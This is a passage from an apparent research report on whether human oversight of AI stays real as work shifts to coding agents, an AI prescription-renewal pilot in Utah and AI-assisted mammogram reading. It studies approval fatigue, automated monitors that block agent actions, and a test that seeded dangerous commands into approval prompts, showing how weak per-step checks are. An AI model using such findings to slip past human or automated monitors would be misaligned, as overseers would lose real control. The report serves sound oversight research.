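The users who stayed were certainly unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, also suggests that it matters who stays, because it found that the autonomy people gave their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of work.

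The models improved over the same months. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users who check a more reliable agent less often are not necessarily careless. The work also changed. According to Anthropic, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October to 19% in April. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

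A better study would need two comparisons. Following the same people over time would remove the effect of some users leaving. Comparing them with newcomers who use the same model in the same month for similar tasks would remove the effect of models improving.

### Independent logs

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code that developers kept rose from under 20% to over 50%, but Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5% of turns throughout.

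These developers did much of their supervising after the agent had stopped. About 46% of their prompts corrected its work, rejected it or reported that it had failed. This is consistent with supervision moving to a different point, but people who publish their logs may be more careful than most. The results are also grouped by month, not by each user's experience, so they cannot confirm or refute the rise in interruptions that Anthropic found.

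In the same logs, however, developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote practically all the code, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. An automated scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the agent-written sessions and 0.15 in the shared ones, so less scrutiny probably explains some of the difference in lines kept. The programs may also have differed in ways that affect security.

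### How much oversight did approval provide?

Both readings assume that approving each action was ever a real check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. Users approved 97% of requests to act. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

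As with VioGén, a high approval rate may only mean that most requests are harmless. But Anthropic also reports a test with seeded errors, in which a research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run even if the tester approved the request. Only 13.6% refused it, with a margin of error of about 2 points. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

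The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline within sessions, because people who approve everything quickly could reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the testers' low catch rate suggests that many users gave up little real oversight when they stopped approving each step.

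Rules set in advance are not necessarily better than approving each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 113 people in which rules that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer unwanted actions than approving each action did. The paper's own interviews and survey suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

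Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to act. In Anthropic's June study, a model listed the decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This split comes closer to measuring real authority than an approval rate does, because it does not depend on who clicked a button. However, it counts every decision equally, even though one choice of command can matter more than ten choices about the plan.

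### When the default changed

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started in "auto mode", unless the user had chosen another default. In this mode, a program checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as risky. A session without manual approval is therefore no longer evidence that the user chose to give it up, so figures from before and after that date are not comparable. The supplier also gains some control, because it decides what the program should block.

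The closest thing to a comparison of outcomes comes from May and June, when auto mode was still optional. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats that use the reviewer. In Anthropic's February study, by contrast, it is the user who interrupts the agent. Logs would be easier to compare if each action had a label showing whether it was approved by a person, by a standing rule, by an automated check or not at all.

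### From one user to a whole organisation

A user who approves everything automatically may still work in a company that supervises agents well. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. But code review does not cover everything an agent does, because actions such as reading a confidential file or deleting data may not show up in the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who reported checking all or most of the agent's code with care also said that they frequently let some kind of action through without looking at it closely. A company therefore needs to measure how well people review code and how well they review actions separately.

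For code, the basic measure is the share of changes that someone other than the agent's user has read before release. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests written partly by AI were accepted faster and had fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written by people alone. The partly AI-written changes may have been simpler, or reviewers may have read them less closely.

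A company should also know who may stop a release and how often that person has done so. To interpret that number, it would need to record what the person examined, how long they had before each release, and whether anyone overruled their objections.

A company can calculate whether it has enough reviewers to check every change properly. Suppose four reviewers each have ten hours a week and a proper review takes half an hour, so they can handle 80 changes a week. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. With that increase, the reviewers would receive 100 changes and could properly check only 80% of them, or would have to cut each review to 24 minutes. If the number doubled to 160, they could properly check half. The company's records could still list every change as approved by a person.

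Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe the same problem in an imagined military headquarters, where an AI system constantly reassigns tasks. The system's output, not the number of staff, determines how many items each officer must monitor, so officers have the least time to intervene when events move fastest. Approval rates rise both when the system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend counting rejections and recording the reasons for them. They also argue that near-universal approval effectively gives the system the authority to decide. That conclusion is too strong if officers examine each recommendation and agree with it, as the officers at station A do in the VioGén example.

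Measures of how much time people spend supervising can mislead too. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on companies' Claude Code logs, found low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns and in 9% of ordinary ones. It defined involvement as the share of a turn during which the person was active. Two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn but 2% of a 100-minute turn, so long turns will almost always seem poorly supervised.

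### No long-term studies of people who supervise agents

These logs all cover months, and none includes a test of what users can do without the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that continued use of agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them, but describes the evidence as "emerging". The trial of programmers learning a new library gives some reason for concern about beginners, but it lasted little more than an hour and tested a chat assistant rather than an agent.

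The gap also exists outside programming. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, for example by diagnosing faults and proposing repairs. Its searches, which covered work published up to 28 August 2026, found no study whose main purpose was to follow the people working with such an agent over a long period. The searches concentrated on technical research, so they could have missed a study published elsewhere.

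Bilal and colleagues call for long-term studies of deskilling, tiredness from constant reviewing, and the handover from agent to human. Handover matters especially in network operations because engineers, like pilots, may have to take over during a failure. A study could record how long engineers take to work out what the agent has changed, and whether they can then find the fault without its help.

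Programming may be a poor guide to what such studies would find in other fields. Anthropic points out that people can test software and compare versions before releasing it, which makes it easier to let an agent work and to check its output afterwards. Where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, people who stop approving each step may have no easy way to catch mistakes later.

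## Utah's prescription renewals: a written schedule for handing over a decision

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, would decide whether people in the state may keep taking medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. Unlike users of coding agents, who could stop approving each step whenever they liked, the state wrote down in advance how the AI would take over this decision from physicians and how many cases physicians would check before each stage.

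State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah granted the waiver through a programme that temporarily relaxes state rules for one company and one product so that officials can gather evidence on whether to change the rules.

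### The agreement and its three phases

The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although the published text is still titled *Draft Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy). It covers 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares these details with Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one.

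| Phase | Cases, as signed in October 2025 | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Accounts differ on whether the 250 is a total or applies to each type of drug. The signed agreement sets a total of 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and one patient may have several.

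A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal in all three phases, but from phase 2 onwards that physician may not have read the case before the patient collects the medicine. The state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. The physician therefore keeps formal authority, while real authority over routine renewals passes to the AI at the start of phase 2. The date of that handover will be on record, whereas researchers studying Virginia's courts had to infer from years of sentencing data how much the risk score influenced judges.

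### The first five months

The state published the first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

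TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed that 69% of the cases the AI referred to them needed their attention, and thought it had been too cautious about the other 31%. The results for every 100 requests are roughly as follows.

| | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
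| AI passed the case on (28) | 19 | 9 (thought it too cautious) |

The 97% figure comes from a method that favored a high score. Second physicians examined only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so their answers could raise the score but not lower it. If they had read every recommendation and also hesitated over 9%, with both physicians hesitating over the same 3%, each would have hesitated alone over another 6%. At least one physician would have accepted 97% of the recommendations, as reported, but both would have accepted only 85%.

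Utah's newer pilots for first prescriptions can advance only if physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time. Doctronic would pass that test with an agreement rate of 97% and fail it with 91% or 85%. The Doctronic agreement requires the company to report how often physicians and the AI agree, but sets no minimum rate.

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits if its system advances. The state has since started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists outside checks of the company's data among the improvements to the pilot. According to the slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is plausible, but to establish it, two physicians would have to independently judge the same ordinary cases, not only the disputed ones.

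An outside evaluator would also need more than Doctronic's files, because physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts does not reliably show laboratory results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a change, the AI and the physician can agree on the wrong answer. Physicians may also agree partly out of deference, as with Spanish police officers and VioGén, if they see the AI's recommendation before they decide.

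About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

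### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it argued that people with medical training must review every such proposal beforehand. The board also disputed that renewals are routine, writing that each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board added that financial motives must not override patients' safety.

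State officials replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The AI had to ask about side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the medicine was working, and had to pass complex cases to a physician. Patients also had to see a physician regularly. The officials denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal, but invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

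Both sides may be right about consultation, since the state could have consulted physicians without consulting the board. The state's best safety argument, that a physician approved every renewal, applies only to phase 1. It was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but the board objects to renewals that no physician has assessed, which the agreement allows from phase 2. The regular appointments partly answer this objection, because they limit how long a patient can go without seeing a clinician.

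Other organisations shared the board's concern. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wrote that the state could not safely treat renewals as low-risk work to automate. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that AI should complement physicians' judgement, not replace it.

### Changes since April

In a May memorandum, the office proposed separate rules for riskier drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, and the case would go to a physician if any answer was worrying. Patients on these drugs would need current laboratory results on file, a visit with a physician after about 90 days and a review twice a year. The office proposed similar checks for steroids and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. It also wrote that the list already excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory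 monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed requirement for current laboratory results.

The state has since removed flecainide (a drug for irregular heartbeat) and a headache medicine containing butalbital, which leaves 190 drugs. It has also set up a working group with the medical board.

Doctronic was still in phase 1 about seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. The office decides whether to grant an extension, according to its FAQ. The FAQ already covers pilots approved in October 2026 but doesn't mention whether the office has granted one.

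Utah expanded the programme in October by approving three more pilots, one of which will issue first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The technology could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The rules for first prescriptions are stricter than Doctronic's. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the opening phase, and the AI must not miss any case it should have stopped.

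### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because rare errors may not turn up in so few cases. If each renewal has a probability p of containing a serious error, the chance of finding none in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

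(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 250 cases the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 250 would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
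|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% (1 in 83) | 78% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2 together) | 0.24% (1 in 417) | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Almost zero |

A system that makes one serious error in 1,000 renewals would therefore probably pass phase 1 without making any. At 100,000 renewals a year, it would make about 100. A clean record in the first 250 cases is good evidence that serious errors are uncommon, but almost no evidence about harms that affect one patient in several thousand.

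The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 2.4% even after 250 renewals with none found. Doctronic's co-founder also told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, all three renewals may be wrong for the same reason, so they provide less information about the error rate than renewals for three different people.

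A mistaken renewal can also take weeks to cause harm. In phase 1, physicians can stop the errors they notice, so that phase measures wrong recommendations more than injuries. In later phases, Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but it may never hear about a patient who goes to hospital without contacting the company.

### Why it matters which drugs the state counts together

Under the original rule, all the drugs shared one total. Suppose that 240 of the 250 cases involve antihistamines, vitamins and other low-risk products, and ten involve blood thinners. If the AI makes no serious errors with the low-risk products but gets 5% of the blood-thinner cases seriously wrong, there is a 60% chance that all 250 will be clean. The ten blood-thinner cases on their own would leave an error rate of up to 26% possible. (The exact formula is necessary here, because 3/n is too rough for such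 a small number.)

Counting each group separately helps, since 250 clean cases with blood thinners would lower that limit to 1.2%. But the result depends on how the state defines the groups. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and the blood thinner class includes both aspirin and apixaban. If these classes are the groups, 250 prescriptions made up mostly of aspirin would show little about apixaban. The state could avoid this by grouping drugs by how a wrong renewal would cause harm, for example through bleeding or kidney damage.

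Having several groups also raises the chance that an unsafe one will pass by luck. Suppose there are nine groups, each with a true serious error rate of 1%, and a group advances if its 250 cases are clean. Each group has only an 8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the nine passes is 53%. To rule out a rate of 1.2% with the same 95% confidence across all nine groups, the state would need about 430 clean cases in each.

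### Is there any evidence for choosing 250?

The agreement gives no reason for the number. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Two of the study's authors are Doctronic's founders. More importantly, the study compared diagnoses and treatment plans for new complaints, so it does not show how often the AI wrongly renews an old prescription or how many renewals physicians should check.

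Starting with a modest number is defensible because physicians still review every decision in phase 2, so the first 250 cases only have to justify moving the check from before the renewal to afterwards. A sample of 250 is also large enough to measure ordinary disagreement, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points at 91% agreement, but it is far too small to measure rare, severe errors.

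The risk the change adds depends on how soon the later review happens. State officials wrote that it would follow "soon after" the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline. A review the same afternoon might stop a wrong prescription before the patient takes any pills, while a review a month later might come after the patient has finished a 30-day supply.

To justify a number, the state would first need to know how often physicians make serious errors in ordinary renewals. Its memorandum says that covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and that precise national data on how closely they look are limited. Independent physicians could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of conventional renewals against the patients' full records. If they found a serious error in one of every 500, and the state wanted good evidence that the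 AI was no worse, it would need about 1,500 AI renewals without a serious error. If reviewers found one serious error by the AI, the state would need about 2,400 renewals in total. For drugs that can cause a fatal bleed, the state might reasonably demand a lower error rate and therefore more cases.

Any such number applies to one version of the system. Doctronic's other co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its referrals too cautious. That might help patients, but the AI would then be approving cases it would previously have referred as doubtful, and earlier results would not show how well it handles them. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-policy researcher at Stanford, has warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without the same scrutiny.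 A sound schedule would specify which changes restart the count.

The monthly samples in phase 3 may not catch such a problem quickly. Suppose Doctronic handles 2,000 renewals a month and an update causes a serious error in one of every 200, so ten patients a month receive a wrong renewal. Even if reviewers recognised every error they saw, a 5% sample would include at least one of these errors in only about 39% of months, and a 10% sample in about 63%.

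### The schedule does not test the physicians

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and how quickly renewals reach the pharmacy. It does not require anyone to test the physicians, so a group of medicines could pass through all three phases without anyone finding out whether physicians can still recognise a bad renewal or resume the work if the AI fails.

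The risk of deskilling is probably modest for now. Doctors elsewhere in Utah still renew prescriptions, and Doctronic's physicians would still get some practice. If the AI continued to refer 28% of requests to physicians, they would decide 280 of every 1,000 themselves in phase 3 and check another 36 to 72 of the AI's renewals. That is about a third of all requests, but most would be cases the AI had already flagged as difficult. Physicians would get much less practice at spotting a dangerous renewal among many that look routine, and the monthly sample depends on that skill.

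Taking back the work also requires enough people. Suppose Doctronic renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and a proper review takes three minutes. Checking all of them takes 500 hours a month, while checking a tenth takes 50. A company that had cut its staff to match the smaller sample could not return to full review immediately, however skilled its remaining physicians were. Utah's pilots for first prescriptions depend on being able to do so, because the system must return to full physician review immediately after a severe injury.

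To include physicians in the schedule, the state would need to test them before they start working with the AI. Each physician could decide 100 past renewal requests using complete medical records, without seeing a recommendation. Independent experts would have already identified the serious problems in those records. The physicians would repeat the test every six months with new cases of similar difficulty, as would a comparison group who still handled renewals without AI.

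Supervisory skill needs a separate test, and phase 1 is a good time to run one with seeded errors because no renewal reaches a pharmacy until a physician has approved it. Doctronic could add fictional patients with dangerous drug interactions to the review queue and block their prescriptions even if a physician approved them. The state would then know how many serious errors reviewers miss, and it also needs that number to interpret a clean record. In phases 2 and 3, Doctronic could add the fictional cases to the queue for later review without sending any prescriptions.

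The state could test how well people take over by switching off the AI for a day, with notice to patients and extra staff on call, and measuring how long patients wait and how many decisions independent reviewers would change. It would also have to decide in advance what happens after a poor result. The agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it sets no score at which a group of medicines must return from phase 2 to phase 1. If physicians miss too many seeded errors, the state could keep the group of medicines in phase 1 while the physicians retrain, or hire more reviewers before allowing the AI to send renewals directly. Setting the score for a return to phase 1 requires evidence on how skill changes with practice and a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

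## Breast screening: minimum caseloads when AI takes over readings

Breast screening programmes require the people who read their images to keep up a minimum amount of practice, which Utah's agreement does not require of physicians. These minimums predate present-day AI, and a programme that uses AI to save work could leave many of its readers below them.

A reader, usually a radiologist, examines a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decides whether she can wait for her next routine screening or should be recalled for more tests. In double reading, two people read each woman's images, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) cites studies in which a second reading caught an additional 6% to 15% of cancers. But double reading takes twice the work, and according to *Viewpoint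 on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

### How regulators chose the minimums

US federal rules (eCFR, *§ 900.12 Quality standards*) require doctors to read at least 960 mammography examinations in 24 months, an average of 480 a year. Those who fall short can return to independent work after at most 240 supervised readings. In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires double reading and expects each reader to report 5,000 cases a year. At least 4,000 must be screening cases, and the reader must be the first of the two readers for at least 1,500. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest 3,500 to 11,000 readings a year.

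Like the recency rules for pilots, these minimums count activity and do not measure skill. England also checks skill directly by requiring each reader to take part in external test schemes and compare their recalls and cancer detection with their colleagues' every year.

None of the numbers marks a point where researchers had seen accuracy drop. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council say that regulators chose 960 to preserve access to screening, "in the absence of any data" favouring a particular number. England's 5,000 was originally based on expert opinion, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021). The European guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for their range as very low.

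### Does reading more make people more accurate?

*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* provides some of the best evidence, from 759 readers in England and 6.1 million women. The figures below come from a statistical model of the readers' results and cover only cases in which the person was the first reader.

| Readings per year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
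|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

People who read more images raised fewer false alarms and found just as many cancers. Practice may explain this, but programmes may also give more work to people who are already good at it. High-volume readers also read in longer sessions, which seem to reduce false alarms regardless of volume. The researchers had no data on years of experience, so they could not adjust for it. They also did not count cancers that both readers missed.

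Other studies have found small effects or none. In Norway, the share of cancers that radiologists detected rose with volume up to 10,000 readings a year, but AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* describes the differences as small. A study of 124 US radiologists, reviewed by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, measured accuracy as the chance of rating an image with cancer as more suspicious than one without. That chance was 92% both for those who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year and for those who read more than 2,000. The evidence that higher volume reduces false alarms is fairly good, though it does not prove cause. The evidence that it improves detection is weak, and no study shows a sudden change at 5,000 readings a year.

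### The Swedish MASAI trial

Some of the strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10 (7.2% of the total), and one radiologist read nearly all the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start but turned on the AI's marks around suspicious spots only after looking at the images themselves.

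The ASCO Post's *AI-supported screen reading vs standard double reading in mammography screening* reported that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44.3% in the interim results for the first 80,000 women. The reduction in the full trial was 44.2%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

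| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer who were correctly not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish a reduction. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The share of cancers detected at screening rose mostly because screening found more cancers, 338 with AI and 262 without. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share would still have risen to 78%. Some of the 76 extra cancers might otherwise have been found only after the two years. Others might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early growths.

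### What MASAI does not show about its readers

These results are good evidence that the programme works at least as well with AI as without it. They don't show whether its radiologists became better or worse at reading without AI, because the trial compared two ways of screening and the same 16 radiologists worked in both. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

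The standard group comes closest to a test of unaided work. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones suggests that radiologists in this group found about 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 40,000 and 4.6 among the remaining 13,000. In the AI group, detection rose from 6.1 to 7.2. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. The figures would also fit a loss of unaided skill, but chance could easily produce either change. Reading in pairs can also hide one radiologist's decline if the other catches the missed cancers.

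The trial was also a weak test of how less practice affects radiologists' skills. Two radiologists still read the scans of half the women without AI, so the radiologists' combined reading workload fell by only about 22%. In a programme that adopted the AI procedure for everyone, it would fall by about 44%.

### From 5,000 readings to 2,800

Suppose an English reader does exactly the minimum of 5,000 screening readings a year. If the programme adopts the Swedish procedure and keeps all its staff, the reader's load falls by 44%, to 2,800. That is far below the English minimum and also below the European range, though nearly six times the US minimum. The reader would have needed about 8,900 readings a year beforehand to still have 5,000 afterwards. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases* reports that a Danish programme cut its readings by 33.5%, which would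 leave this reader with about 3,300, also below the English minimum.

The reader could not make up the difference by reading cases from patients who already have symptoms, because at least 4,000 of the 5,000 cases must come from screening. But they would easily meet the separate minimum of 1,500 first readings. Every woman still needs a first reader, so almost all the readings saved are second readings. These may have been less valuable practice than first readings if second readers often know their colleague's opinion, as the English researchers say happens in many centres.

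The reader would also lose a source of feedback, since a colleague's disagreement can reveal a missed cancer or a needless recall. The NHS Breast Screening Programme advises pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones where possible. Single reading would make this pairing impossible. No one knows how much readers learn from double reading. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reviewed the field and found no study of how it affects readers' skill over time.

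### Fewer images, but harder ones

AI also changes which images people read. The next table applies the MASAI proportions to 1,000 women and leaves out meetings to settle disagreements. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the AI clears the 400 lowest-scoring women with no human reading, and two people read all the rest.

| | Total readings | Readings of the 72 highest-scoring women | Readings of the 400 lowest-scoring women |
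|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | 2,000 | 144 | 800 |
| MASAI procedure | 1,072 | 144 | 400 |
| AI clears the easiest images alone | 1,200 | 144 | 0 |

In both AI systems, readers see the most suspicious images as often as before. If most cancers receive high scores, readers also see nearly as many cancers, but they lose practice with normal breasts. A rule that counts readings would rank the third system above the second, although the third system's readers never see an easy image.

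This could matter because most women who attend screening are healthy, and a reader has to know how varied healthy breasts look. The English data link higher reading volume with fewer false alarms but not with better cancer detection. If practice is the reason, readers who see fewer normal images should start to recall too many women before they start to miss cancers. The problem would be greatest if the AI failed and they had to read everyone's images again. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it could soon matter in practice. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) described a Dutch strategy in which AI decides alone when its confidence is high, which would cut the workload by nearly 40%. The researchers plan to study it in 84,000 women.

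### When the AI is wrong

In the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in mammography, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of these ratings were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

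Experience therefore gave some protection, but only five participants were very experienced. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones but included no comparison without suggestions, so it does not show how many of the errors participants would have made on their own. It also took place outside the clinic, so mistakes harmed no patients. The eye-tracking study in Sánchez's 2026 review is consistent with these results.

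MASAI has since shown that its radiologists were able to reject high AI scores in real screening. They recalled only 2.1% of women in the AI group, although the AI had rated 7.2% as high risk. They were told to recall everyone in the 1.2% with the highest scores except obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group. The rate of false alarms was almost the same as without AI.

Wrong low scores are more dangerous because only one person then reads the images, and that person has seen the low score. Hernström and colleagues showed readers the scores partly to make them less inclined to recall low-risk women. The overall results suggest that the extra cancers found outweighed any missed in this way, but they don't show how many were missed. The researchers could find out by running the AI on the stored images from the standard group and comparing how often readers found low-scoring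 cancers with and without seeing the score.

### Four remedies and what they assume

A programme could avoid the problem by keeping two readers for everyone. Caseloads would stay as they are, but the programme would save no readings. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer recommends this approach, with AI as an aid to both readers, and advises against replacing double reading with one reader and AI. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. A programme that wants to save readings has four main options.

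| Remedy | What it assumes about skill |
|---|---|
| Fewer readers, with 5,000 readings each | Skill depends on the number of readings, whatever the mix of images |
| A lower minimum | People stay about as skilled with 2,800 readings as with 5,000 |
| Counting AI-assisted readings, with extra weight for hard images | Reading with an AI score on the screen maintains the same skill as reading without it |
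| Test sets with the AI off | A test shows a decline early enough for retraining to reverse it |

Reducing the number of readers keeps each one's caseload up but leaves little spare capacity. Suppose 40 people read the images of 100,000 women twice each year, at 5,000 readings per person. If AI cut the readings by 44%, 22 people could do the rest at about the same pace. If the AI then failed for a long time, those 22 would each have to do about 9,100 readings a year. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* cites Norwegian data in which detection tended to worsen above 10,000. The minimum would not be a problem in a service so short of staff that it already has only 22 readers, because the AI would bring each of them down to about 5,100.

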